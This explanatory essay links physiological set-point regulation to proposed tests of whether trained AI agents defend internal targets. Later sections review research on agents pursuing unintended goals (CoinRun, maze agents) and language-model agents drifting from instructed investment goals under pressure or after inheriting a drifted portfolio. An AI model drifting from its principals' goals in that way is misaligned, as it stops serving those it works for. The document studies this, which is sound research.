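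$$u = k\big(r - (x + e)\big) = k\big((r - e) - x\big)$$

so a sensor that reads 1 °C too low is equivalent to a target that is 1 °C higher. In the proportional tank, raising the reference from 100 to 110 litres would have had exactly the same effect as the float that read 10 litres too low. A dog with a cooled hypothalamus therefore behaves like a dog with a fever. By the same reasoning, the shivering of a feverish patient can't show whether the illness has raised a target or made the sensors report too low a temperature. To find out, a researcher would have to record the sensors' own signals at a known temperature, with and without fever.

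### Does defence need a stored target?

Cabanac (2006), in *Adjustable set point*, defends the idea that Hammel introduced. Cabanac defines the set point as the value at which a regulated variable settles when nothing outside disturbs it. This value may come from a signal that the system compares with the variable, or from the system's structure. He argues that physiologists who give up the concept of a set point must also give up the concepts of fever and its opposite, anapyrexia, in which the body actively lowers its temperature.

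Mitchell and colleagues also want to keep the term, but only for the body temperature at which one particular response begins. Sweating, shivering and changes in blood flow to the skin each have their own controller and threshold. Under a steady heat load, body temperature has to stay above the threshold for sweating, just as the proportional tank had to stay above 100 litres while the hose ran. On this view, no single temperature is the body's target. Mitchell and colleagues list Cabanac's phrase "the value defended by a regulation" among the faulty definitions.

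A water tank with two floats can defend a level without a target. One float opens an outlet valve when the water rises, and the other opens an inlet valve when it falls. No part of the tank holds a reference signal. The levels at which the valves open depend on the floats and the lengths of their levers, so changing the length of a lever changes the defended level.

The disagreement with Cabanac is partly about words, since the length of a lever is the kind of structural feature he accepts as a set point. Fever can also be explained without his view, because thresholds can rise without a central target. But whether the body has one adjustable set point or several independent thresholds is a factual question. Suppose that a person normally stops shivering at 36.5 °C and starts to sweat at 37.3 °C. If a fever raises a single set point by 2 °C, these thresholds should become 38.5 and 39.3 °C.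 If only one moves, or they move by different amounts, a single set point can't explain the change. If they move together, the cause could still be a change in the sensors they share.

A change in gain can also look like a change of target. Mitchell and colleagues report that people who get used to heat sweat more for each degree of deviation. Suppose someone has a threshold of 37 °C and must lose an extra 400 watts. Body temperature settles at 38 °C if the gain is 400 watts per degree and at 37.8 °C if the gain is 500, although the threshold is the same. Measurements at several workloads would distinguish a lower threshold from a steeper response.

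The psychologists Ramsay and Woods are more sceptical. In *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation* (2014), they point out that neither Cannon, who coined the word homeostasis, nor his predecessor Claude Bernard claimed that the body holds its variables at fixed values. Bechtel and Bich, in *Situating homeostasis in organisms* (2024), trace that narrower idea to the cyberneticists, who studied control in machines and animals in the mid-twentieth century. Ramsay and Woods go further in a later article and reject set points, error signals and central controllers altogether as descriptions of physiology. Mitchell and colleagues reply that misuse of these terms is no reason to abandon them.

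Ramsay and Woods also stress that animals learn to act before a disturbance arrives, which complicates the test based on the order of events. For example, blood glucose falls slightly before a meal. The fall could be a deficit that makes the animal eat, or the animal may expect a meal and release insulin early, which limits the rise in glucose after eating. An early change in effort is therefore evidence of a moved target only if the animal had no cue that the disturbance was coming.

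Their 2014 article also examines *allostasis*, a rival to homeostasis that Sterling and Eyer proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain changes the levels the body defends to suit the circumstances, so a person under stress might defend a higher blood pressure. Ramsay and Woods complain that allostasis has no clear operational definition. Without one, it is open to the same objection as the adjustable set point, because any new level could count as suitable.

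### A set point that varies with the disturbance

Risvoll, Thorsen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable setpoint as a relaxing component in physiological control*, analyse biochemical controllers whose level shifts a little under load. In one of them, a controller substance $E$ brings in more of the regulated substance $A$. The cell makes $E$ at a constant rate $s$ and breaks it down faster when there is more $A$:

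$$\frac{dE}{dt} = s - V\,\frac{E}{K + E}\,g(A)$$

Here $V$ is the maximum rate of breakdown, and $g(A)$ rises from 0 towards 1 as $A$ increases. When $E$ stops changing,

$$g(A) = \frac{s}{V}\left(1 + \frac{K}{E}\right)$$

If $K$ is zero, $E$ drops out of the equation, and $A$ always returns to the same level, as under integral control. Otherwise the level of $A$ depends on $E$, and so on how hard the controller is working. With $s/V = 0.5$, $K = 1$ and $g(A) = A/(100 + A)$, $A$ settles at about 110.5 when $E$ is 20. If the cell then starts to lose $A$ faster and $E$ rises to 50, $A$ settles at about 104.1.

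We can say that the set point is 100 and the controller leaves errors of 10.5 and 4.1, or that the set point moved from 110.5 to 104.1 and the controller reached it both times. Risvoll and colleagues prefer the second description, but both follow the same equation, so no measurement of $A$ and $E$ can distinguish them.

The level of sodium in the blood, for example, varies with how much salt a person eats. In the 1980s, Hollenberg placed a fixed set point at the sodium level of someone who eats no salt, while Bonventre and Leaf argued that the body regulates sodium without a fixed set point. More precise measurements of sodium and salt intake wouldn't necessarily have settled the argument.

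Letting the level shift has the advantage of giving the controller less to do. The proportional pump, for example, removed less water than the integral one because the higher level increased the leak. Risvoll and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured controllers that save effort in this way.

A model with a variable set point can still be refuted. Once a researcher has measured the constants, the equation gives one steady level of $A$ for each level of $E$, and the model fails if the system settles at a different combination after a new disturbance. If the researcher instead recalculates the set point after each disturbance, no disturbance can refute the model.

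### Looking for the target itself

Tests of effort can show that a system defends a level, and how strongly. Feeding it false readings can show which sensors it uses. But a raised reference signal, a sensor that reads too low and a longer lever on a float can all have the same effect on level and effort, so these tests can't show that a target value is stored anywhere in the system.

Physiologists have looked for a set point inside the brain. Some neurons in the hypothalamus fire faster or slower as its temperature changes, while others fire at a steady rate. The steady neurons seemed to be a natural source of a reference signal, but a steady signal is a reference only if the brain compares the temperature-sensitive neurons' firing with it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, most thermal physiologists no longer think a reference signal is necessary. For body weight, a commentary published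 by SSIB on Wirtshafter and Davis's paper notes that nobody had found a set point in the nervous system forty years after they asked for evidence of one.

To show convincingly that the body has a target temperature, researchers would have to find a part that encodes only that target. Altering that part should shift the defended temperature without affecting the accuracy of the sensors or the gain of any response. Researchers should also be able to read the target from that part before the body reaches it, for instance at the start of a fever.

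## How would these tests be run on a trained agent?

A trained agent is in some ways easier to study than a rat. An experimenter can copy it, run the copies in identical worlds, and change a single number in one of them. But the agent learned how to choose actions through training, so its design doesn't show what it holds steady, if anything. *Ensoul* (2023) points out that Powers's test works the same way on natural and artificial systems, though it can't reveal everything a system could control.

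### The protocol

The tests from control theory and physiology combine into eight steps.

1. *Choose candidate variables.* These are quantities that stay steady when nobody interferes, such as a robot's battery charge or the money left in a budget. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, separates internal variables that influence control from "passive telemetry", readings that have no such influence. A steady quantity could be either.
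2. *Freeze the weights.* The weights are the numbers in the agent's network that training adjusts. They must stay the same throughout the test.
3. *Define effort in advance.* It could be steps walked, path length, reward given up or, for a language model, tokens of text produced. The experimenter must not calculate it from the level.
4. *Record the undisturbed level*, including how much it normally varies.
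5. *Work out the passive prediction.* Record the agent's actions in an undisturbed run, then replay them in the disturbed world with the same random events. The recording can't react, so it shows where the level goes when nothing opposes the disturbance.
6. *Change the world.* Apply parameter changes and sustained disturbances one at a time, in several sizes and in both directions.
7. *Falsify the sensor reading* by a constant amount.
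8. *Repeat with other agents* that had the same training but started from different random weights. A thousand runs of one agent are still evidence about only one agent.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar schedule for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Each evaluation lasted 50 episodes. The early episodes gave a baseline, and at episode 15 the experimenters introduced one of eight perturbations, such as a force of 5 or 10 newtons on the torso, gravity 10 per cent stronger, or random noise in the agent's observations. A constant error in the observations would be more useful than noise for finding a set point, because it should move a regulated level by a predictable amount, whereas noise tends to average out.

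In an agent built on a large language model, the context (the text it has read and written so far) can change behaviour even when the weights are frozen. Every run should therefore start from the same context, without notes saved from earlier runs. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent in terms of control theory, with the context as its state, the model's way of choosing actions as its regulator, and what its tools return as its feedback. The sensor test is easy to run because the experimenter can edit that feedback. For example, if the agent seems to keep a company's computing bill near 50 dollars a day, the experimenter can change the billing tool's reply to read 70.

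### Two foragers

The following experiment is a proposal, so its numbers are predictions and not results. Two simulated animals each have an energy store and a gauge that reads it. The store loses a tenth of its contents every day. An agent that walks $m$ steps in a day finds

$$F = 0.5\sqrt{m}$$

units of food, with diminishing returns because it eats the nearest food first. A walk of 100 steps brings in 5 units, which balances the daily loss from a store of 50.

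The first agent is a *regulator*, whose reward depends on how close its store stays to 50. The second is a *maximizer*, whose reward is the food it eats minus 0.025 units for each step. For a day of $m$ steps, that is $0.5\sqrt{m} - 0.025m$, which is highest at 100 steps. So its store also rests at 50, though its reward doesn't depend on the store. An empty store must do no harm in this world, because if it ended the run, the maximizer would also have a reason to keep some energy in reserve.

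Both agents train in worlds with varying amounts of food and rates of drain, so they can learn to respond to these. The experimenter makes two changes only in the test: adding free energy directly to the store and making the gauge give a false reading.

| Change | Replayed actions: store, steps | Regulator: store, steps | Maximizer: store, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 100 | 50, 100 | 50, 100 |
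| Each walk finds a fifth less food | 40, 100 | 50, 156 | 32, 64 |
| Drain doubles to a fifth a day | 25, 100 | 50, 400 | 25, 100 |
| 2 units of free energy a day | 70, 100 | 50, 36 | 70, 100 |
| Gauge reads 20 too high | 50, 100 | 30, 36 | 50, 100 |

When food thins out, the regulator walks farther and the maximizer walks less, because an extra step now yields less food. The maximizer's store ends up lower than the replayed actions would leave it, so its response makes the drop bigger. The maximizer's effort doesn't respond to drain or free energy. With the false gauge, the regulator lets its store fall to 30, where the gauge reads 50.

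Real agents would match these figures only roughly. A regulator whose reward also penalizes walking would let its store fall a little, as proportional control does. If it could walk only 300 steps a day, its store would settle at about 43 when the drain doubled. The maximizer might also react to the gauge. In training, a full store often meant plentiful food, so the agent may have learned to use the gauge to estimate how much food there is. It would then walk more when the gauge read too high, whereas a regulator would walk less.

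The runs also have to be long enough for the system to settle, because a slow change to a new level can look like defence of the old one, as with the loggerhead turtles. A store that loses a tenth of its contents a day needs about 46 days after a change to cover 99 per cent of the distance to its new level.

### Agents with a known set point

Before testing an agent whose goals are unknown, the experimenter should try the protocol on agents whose reward contains a set point. Keramati and Gutkin developed a way to train them, *homeostatic reinforcement learning*. It defines a *drive*, which measures how far the agent's internal state is from its set point, and rewards the agent for reducing it. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, give the drive for $N$ internal variables as

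$$d(x_t) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |x_i^* - x_{i,t}|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

where $x_i^*$ is the set point of variable $i$, and $n$ and $m$ (here not the number of steps) are whole numbers. The reward for moving from one state to the next is $d(x_t) - d(x_{t+1})$. With one store, a set point of 50 and both exponents equal to 1, a meal that raises the store from 40 to 46 earns 6 points. The same meal at 50 costs 6 points.

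Keramati and Gutkin showed that maximizing this reward over time is equivalent to minimizing the drive. The proof takes one line. If each later reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it, with $\gamma$ below 1, the total is

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (d_t - d_{t+1}) = d_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} d_t$$

The starting state fixes $d_0$, so the agent can increase its total reward only by keeping later drives small.

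The original version isn't well suited to these tests because the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so the agent can stop once it reaches its set point. In the 2021 version, the state drifts continuously, so the agent has to keep acting. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) describes such an agent in a square space with two resources, whose set points are 1 and 2. The agent can walk, run, consume a resource or rest, and it becomes tired.

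The agent receives only the differences between its internal levels and their set points. An experimenter could add 0.5 to the first difference and leave the second unchanged. If the agent regulates both resources, the first level should settle at 0.5 instead of 1, and the second should stay at 2. If the second level also changes, the experimenter needs to find out whether both levels depend on something in common, such as the energy used to walk between the resources.

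Training an agent on a reward with a set point may not produce a regulator, so a hand-written program that forages whenever the gauge reads below 50 is a safer positive control. The replayed actions are a suitable negative control. If the protocol misclassifies either control, there is no point in applying it to harder cases.

### What asymmetry adds

The four changes in the table don't distinguish the regulator from a third kind of agent, a *minimum-seeker*. Its reward penalizes a store below 50 but not one above 50, and includes a small penalty for each step. It also rests at 50, because a fuller store would take extra walking. Like the regulator, it walks less when it gets free energy or when its gauge reads too high.

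Some published rewards are one-sided in this way. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) considers a version of homeostatic regulation that counts deviations in only one direction. Candia-Rivera proposes a preferred range for each internal variable, with penalties that may differ above and below it.

To tell the three agents apart, the experimenter needs a push that an agent can't cancel by doing less. Suppose a feeder gives the agent 8 units of food a day, and a thief can take 2 units a day. Even if the agent stops foraging, its store will rise to 80. The agent can switch off either the feeder or the thief for a day by walking 10 steps.

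| Agent | Thief only | Feeder only | Thief and feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Switches thief off | Switches feeder off | Switches both off |
| Maximizer | Switches thief off | Leaves feeder on and keeps foraging | Switches only the thief off |
| Minimum-seeker | Switches thief off | Leaves feeder on and stops foraging | Leaves both on |

The regulator opposes both helpful and harmful pushes, and even walks to the switch to stop free food. The maximizer opposes only the harmful push. The minimum-seeker opposes the thief when its own store would otherwise fall below 50, but ignores the thief when the feeder is on, because its store then settles at 60.

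Without the switches, an experimenter couldn't see that the maximizer resists the theft. The thief takes a fixed amount, so an extra step still earns as much as before, and the maximizer would keep walking 100 steps and eat less. The experimenter might conclude from the unchanged effort that the agent was indifferent to the theft. But when the switches are available, it gives up 0.25 units' worth of walking to save 2 units of food. An agent without a set point may still have a goal, such as getting as much as possible, that has no level at which the agent stops.

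### Habits, lost skill and further learning

An agent can learn to cancel a disturbance from training without sensing its effect. Suppose the world removed 10 units from the agent's store at noon on every training day. The agent may have learned to eat 10 extra units each morning. Its store then looks well defended, but if the experimenter skips the noon loss, the store ends the day about 10 units too high. Changing the size and time of the loss would also expose the habit.

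*Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (Cipresso, 2026) recommends that researchers studying people use some perturbations to build a model of a person's behaviour, then check whether the model produces the same behaviour as the person under new ones. For a trained agent, the new perturbations should also be absent from the agent's training. The experimenter therefore needs a record of what the training worlds contained, which may be hard to get for a commercial language model.

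The opposite mistake is to treat a loss of skill as a lack of defence. If someone rearranges the walls and the regulator's store falls to 20, the agent may simply be lost. A lost regulator should keep searching, so its effort gives a first clue. Another check is to change the world without making the task harder. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with a language model that had to reach a goal square on a grid. They reflected the grid, rotated it, transposed it, or swapped the start and the goal. All four changes preserve the length of the shortest path, so a longer route couldn't explain a failure on the new grid.

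A third check compares the agent with the best it could do given its skills. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a position on a scale between random behaviour and full use of the agent's abilities, which we can write as

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full use}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $R$ is an average score. Suppose that random actions leave the store 30 units from its target on average, full use of the agent's skills would leave it 5 units away, and the agent is 10 units away. Counting distance as a negative score gives $(-10 + 30)/(-5 + 30) = 0.8$. Limited skill therefore accounts for half of the agent's 10-unit error. The hard part is measuring the skills separately. An experimenter can ask a language model to do each part of a task, but a forager can't follow instructions. Its experimenter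 could start it with a nearly empty store and record how far it is able to walk.

Language models can also look indifferent because of what Wang and colleagues call "feedback blindness", in which a model repeats its earlier plan without taking account of what a tool has just returned. A model that ignores a falling balance may not have registered the new figure, so the experimenter should first check that it can report the figure correctly.

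Further training can also look like defence. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) describes an agent that learns faster when its predictions go wrong. After its environment changed, the agent failed for about five episodes. The failures raised its learning rate to about 0.0018, and it then rewrote its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. A graph of its performance would show a dip and a recovery, as if the agent had defended its old level, but its weights had changed. The learning system as a whole may well have restored its performance. To find out whether the policy alone can do so, the experimenter has to repeat the test with learning switched off.

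### Where does the agent end?

Suppose the world contains an automatic charger that tops up the store whenever it falls below 50. The store then has a defended lower limit, even if the agent never moves. Replaying old actions reveals this, because the store still recovers during the replay. But if the charger is bolted to a robot's back, it is no longer obvious whether the robot or its surroundings are defending the charge.

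Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such questions have no answer until someone chooses a frame of reference. An observer has to decide where the agent's boundary lies, which variables to use in tracing the source of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C, which we could describe as having that goal. The mathematics of reinforcement learning doesn't determine the boundary either. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) notes that, under its definitions, swapping actions and observations turns any agent into an environment and vice versa.

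Where we draw the boundary matters less for the tests of a set point than it may seem. If the store falls to 30 when someone makes the gauge read 20 too high, it does so wherever we draw the boundary. The boundary does affect what we call effort and which part we credit with the defence, so an experimenter can choose it before the test, report the choice, and measure the flows on both sides.

### Shifting the signal inside the network

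An experimenter with access to the agent's network can falsify the gauge reading inside the network. The experimenter first records the network's activity at many gauge readings and finds a pattern that grows in proportion to the reading, then adds to this pattern while the gauge itself stays accurate. Adding the equivalent of 10 units should lower the regulator's store to 40 and its daily walk to 64 steps. Adding 20 should lower the store to 30 and the walk to 36 steps. Adding a random pattern of the same strength should not have this effect. If a shift of 20 lowers the store only to 40, the reading probably also reaches the rest of the network through another pathway.

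A network can contain information that its policy doesn't use, so finding the pattern isn't enough. Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small models that read information from a network's activity, to recover the agent's position and the goal's location. A probe can show that the information is there, but to show that behaviour depends on it, someone has to change it and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work by Li and colleagues, who found that a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello had a representation of the board that affected its output.

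A stored target is harder to find. The forager's target was 50 throughout training, so no pattern of activity could vary with it. One solution is to train a new agent that receives a target between 30 and 70 as an input. The experimenter can then look for a pattern that varies with the target, change it to match a target 10 units higher, and check that the store settles 10 units higher. The homeostatic agents of Laurencon and colleagues may contain no such pattern, because the environment subtracts the set point before the agent receives the signal.

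Raising the target by 10 has the same effect on the store as lowering the sensed value by 10, which is why a dog with a cooled hypothalamus behaved like a dog with a fever. In a network, a second task can distinguish these changes. Suppose the agent must also press a button whenever its store is below 30. Lowering the sensed value by 10 will make the agent press the button whenever the store is below 40, while raising the target will leave the threshold at 30.

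### Would the policy change if its consequences did?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a formal test of whether something is an agent. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat fails this test too. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. For the same reason, they say the process of training a reinforcement-learning policy is an agent, but the policy itself generally isn't once training has ended.

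The frozen regulator would also fail Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. If food drained the store instead of filling it, the regulator would still respond to a low store by eating more, and the store would fall further. Yet the same policy holds the store at 50 when food becomes scarcer or the drain doubles, so a system can defend a set point without being an agent in this sense. This is possible because the set-point tests measure how the finished policy behaves, while Kenton and colleagues ask whether a goal shaped it.

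Retraining makes the two questions more closely related. In a world where food drains the store, a newly trained regulator would learn to leave food alone. A newly trained maximizer would still walk 100 steps a day, because its reward counts only food eaten and steps walked. Doubling the drain might not show this difference, since the rule "forage when the gauge reads below 50" works equally well at both rates and retraining need not change it.

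Their method can also show whether an agent values something for itself or only for what it leads to. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and choosing left 30 per cent. If slipping became more likely than not, the mouse would do better to choose left. But if getting the cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice. This shows that it values its position only as a way to get the cheese.

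The same approach would help with a forager that defends its store in a world where an empty store ends the run. The experimenter would retrain it in a world where an empty store does no harm. If the new agent no longer defends its store, the old one was probably defending it only to keep the run from ending.

The formal test assumes that someone has already sorted the variables into events, such as the mouse's position, and the rules behind them, such as the chance of slipping. Ryan Carey, commenting on *Discovering Agents*, a forum post by zac_kenton (2022), objected that a physical system doesn't come sorted this way, and asked whether something like a spinal reflex counts as a policy. In a simulation, the experimenter wrote the rules and can list them, but for a language model used in a company, someone would have to decide what to count as a rule.

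### Measures of goal-directedness

Other researchers measure how well a goal explains behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some degree of competence, than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse moves toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to what the mouse does is

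$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

A random guess scores $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69.

This measure works for goals without a set point, so it can detect the maximizer's goal as well as the regulator's. But its result depends on which situations the data cover. In an undisturbed world, both foragers walk 100 steps a day, so a record of daily steps would fit either goal. Easy goals also get low scores, because many policies would achieve them by accident. An agent that only has to keep its store above 5 could wander almost anywhere and succeed.

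*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead compares two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random from all possible policies. The second, more goal-directed method picks a random reward function and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The score is how many times more likely the second method is than the first to produce the observed policy. Both foragers should score well, since each is close to optimal for a simple reward. A high score is therefore evidence of some goal, but doesn't show whether the goal includes a set point.

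MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score can change when an agent moves to new situations. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals, which still predict behaviour after such a move, from spurious ones that fitted only the original data. The false gauge is one such intervention. When it is used, the goal "keep the store at 50" correctly predicts that the regulator will let its store fall to 30, but predicts the maximizer's behaviour wrongly.

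## What have experiments on trained agents found so far?

Few researchers have set out to test whether a trained agent defends a set point. Most have asked related questions, such as whether an agent learned the goal its trainers intended, or how long it sticks to its instructions. But in several of these experiments, they moved a variable away from its usual value and recorded what followed, which is a partial test for a set point.

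*PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated chemical plants for testing controllers, includes a reactor that a trained agent has to hold at 340 K. The inlet temperature jumps to a random value between 330 and 370 K after 20 timesteps and jumps back after 40. The agents trained on such jumps for 50,000 timesteps and then faced one jump from the training range and one from outside it. Because the target is known, the task could serve as a positive control for the protocol if the experimenter also recorded the agent's effort and falsified its reading of the reactor. The experimenter would have to check whether the agent can see the inlet temperature, because an agent that can see it could cancel the jump without measuring the reactor.

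### Agents that run past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin, which ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and still ran to the end of the level.

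So the agents weren't trying to close the distance to the coin. They might have been seeking the wall at the end of the level, where they had always finished. To check, the researchers made the wall permeable. All 114 times that an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. An agent defending a position beside the wall would have stopped or come back. The usual finishing place was a settling point, where the wall blocked the agents' steady push to the right, as the card blocks James's iron filings. The push looks more like a goal, since the agents get past enemies and obstacles to keep moving, but it isn't aimed at any particular position.

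An experimenter can also mistake accidents for pursuit, because an agent that runs right will pick up some moved coins by chance. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of even a partial interest in coins. The small difference may only reflect practice at avoiding monsters and lava.

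Agents are more likely to pursue a moved coin if its position varied during training. Langosco and colleagues found a large increase when they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to pursue coins anywhere. Such an agent can reach the same goal by different paths. But because the level ends when the agent reaches the coin, these experiments can't show whether it would stay there or return after being pushed away.

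In another game from the 2021 study, an agent kept collecting keys after it had enough. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. This resembles the maximizer in the foraging example more than the regulator. As in CoinRun, the researchers recorded where the agent went and what it collected, but not its effort.

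### A false reading inside a maze agent

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined what this agent did when the cheese was elsewhere. In about 5,000 mazes, the agent reached a square where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It chose the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Three distances, such as the distance from that square to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The agent therefore seems to have two goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

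The researchers then gave the agent a false reading. Halfway through the network, they found 11 channels (grids of activations that correspond roughly to the maze) that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the choice square changed in 40 per cent of 200 cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The 11 per cent is the control, and shows that the channels carry a little information about other things too.

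Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still. The cheese's position probably also affects the agent's decisions through other pathways.

This is good evidence that the agent uses an internal reading of where the cheese is. The experiment only partly resembles the test of the float in the tank, because the researchers didn't measure effort and the agent wasn't holding any quantity steady. Responding to a false reading doesn't show that a system has a set point, since a missile would respond to one too and, unlike a thermostat, it has no level to maintain.

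### Does drift in a conversation have an equilibrium?

Agents built on language models usually get their goals from text, and they may depart from those goals as a conversation gets longer. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured this by comparing each tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, that had the original goal and read the same conversation. Their measure is

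$$D = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

where $q(y)$ and $p(y)$ are the probabilities that the tested model and the reference give to each possible next token $y$ (a word or part of a word). If the tested model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, and the reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1, $D$ is about 0.51. If the models agree exactly, it is zero.

In one task, the models had to rewrite a passage eight times as three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user made increasingly incompatible requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. In another, they played customers of a shop or an airline. Divergence fluctuated around a level instead of growing without limit. In the customer conversations, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent.

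Dongre and colleagues interpret the level as an equilibrium with a restoring force. To estimate it, they fitted the line $\Delta D = a + bD$, where $D$ is the divergence at one turn and $\Delta D$ is its change by the next. If the slope $b$ is negative, divergence tends to move toward $-a/b$, which is the estimated equilibrium.

| Model | Slope: no reminders, reminders | Equilibrium: no reminders, reminders |
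|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96, −1.25 | 1.8, 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.05, −1.01 | 14.8, 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.43, −2.44 | 20.4, 17.6 |

However, a negative slope doesn't require a restoring force. When someone rolls a die repeatedly, the roll after a 6 is lower by 2.5 on average, and the roll after a 1 is higher by 2.5. A line fitted to these changes would have a slope of −1 and an "equilibrium" of 3.5, though nothing pulls the die back to 3.5. Because the rolls are independent, the line would also explain half of the variation in the changes, which is close to the 49 per cent explained for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B without reminders.

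The steepest slope, −2.44, would make the equilibrium unstable. A turn 1 unit too high would lead to one 1.44 too low, then one about 2.1 too high, with the swings continuing to grow. The estimate is probably imprecise, because eight turns provide only seven changes. The results are evidence against divergence that accumulates steadily over these short conversations, but not against a passive system.

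Is a level that moves with reminders a settling point? It could be, because a reminder changes the conditions of the conversation. But a reminder also restates the goal, and turning the dial on a thermostat moves a defended level too. The movement therefore doesn't distinguish the two. (For Llama-3.1-70B, the estimated equilibrium even rose slightly with reminders, although the researchers describe a consistent fall.)

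The choice of variable adds to the difficulty, because a model can't sense its divergence from GPT-4.1 and so probably couldn't defend a particular value of it. It can sense something like the length of its answer. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had a limit of 130 words, wrote 170 and then 160, and returned to about 125 after a reminder. To test for defence, an experimenter could insert one overlong answer into the conversation without a reminder and see whether the model shortens the next one. The experimenter would also need to measure effort, which the study didn't do.

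### Drifted portfolios

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) ran something closer to a displacement test in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They told agents managing a simulated investment fund either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, then used news stories and emails to push them towards the other goal. When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted, whichever goal they were given. A stronger prompt, which told them to ignore the competing goal completely, greatly reduced the drift.

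In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while, then switch to low emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The researchers scored what the agent bought separately from what it still held, which is useful because purchases are a flow and holdings are a level. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks but often failed to sell the wrong ones.

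The difference matters because buying the right stocks can restore a portfolio passively. Suppose a fund holds 100 million dollars of the wrong stocks and receives 10 million of new money each quarter. If the agent puts all the new money into the right stocks and sells nothing, the wrong stocks fall from 100 to 50 per cent of the fund in ten quarters. The portfolio would appear to be returning to its goal, but the agent would have behaved the same way if the fund had held no wrong stocks. An agent that actively corrects the deviation would sell the wrong stocks.

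Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer models in the same simulation. Under pressure alone, the models barely drifted in 30 steps. The researchers then kept up the pressure and had them take over from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently restored the portfolio. In a longer takeover test, GPT-4o-mini had failed to switch goals, and only GPT-5.1 consistently switched within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, as in the passive example.

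Each new model inherited both a displaced portfolio and a long record of wrong trades. An experimenter could separate their effects by giving one copy of the model the displaced portfolio with a clean record, and another copy the record of wrong trades with an undisplaced portfolio. The record probably matters. When Arike and colleagues replaced an agent's earlier actions with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such examples, but one long meaningless message of the same length had much less effect. They consider this only suggestive evidence that the agents copy patterns in their context.

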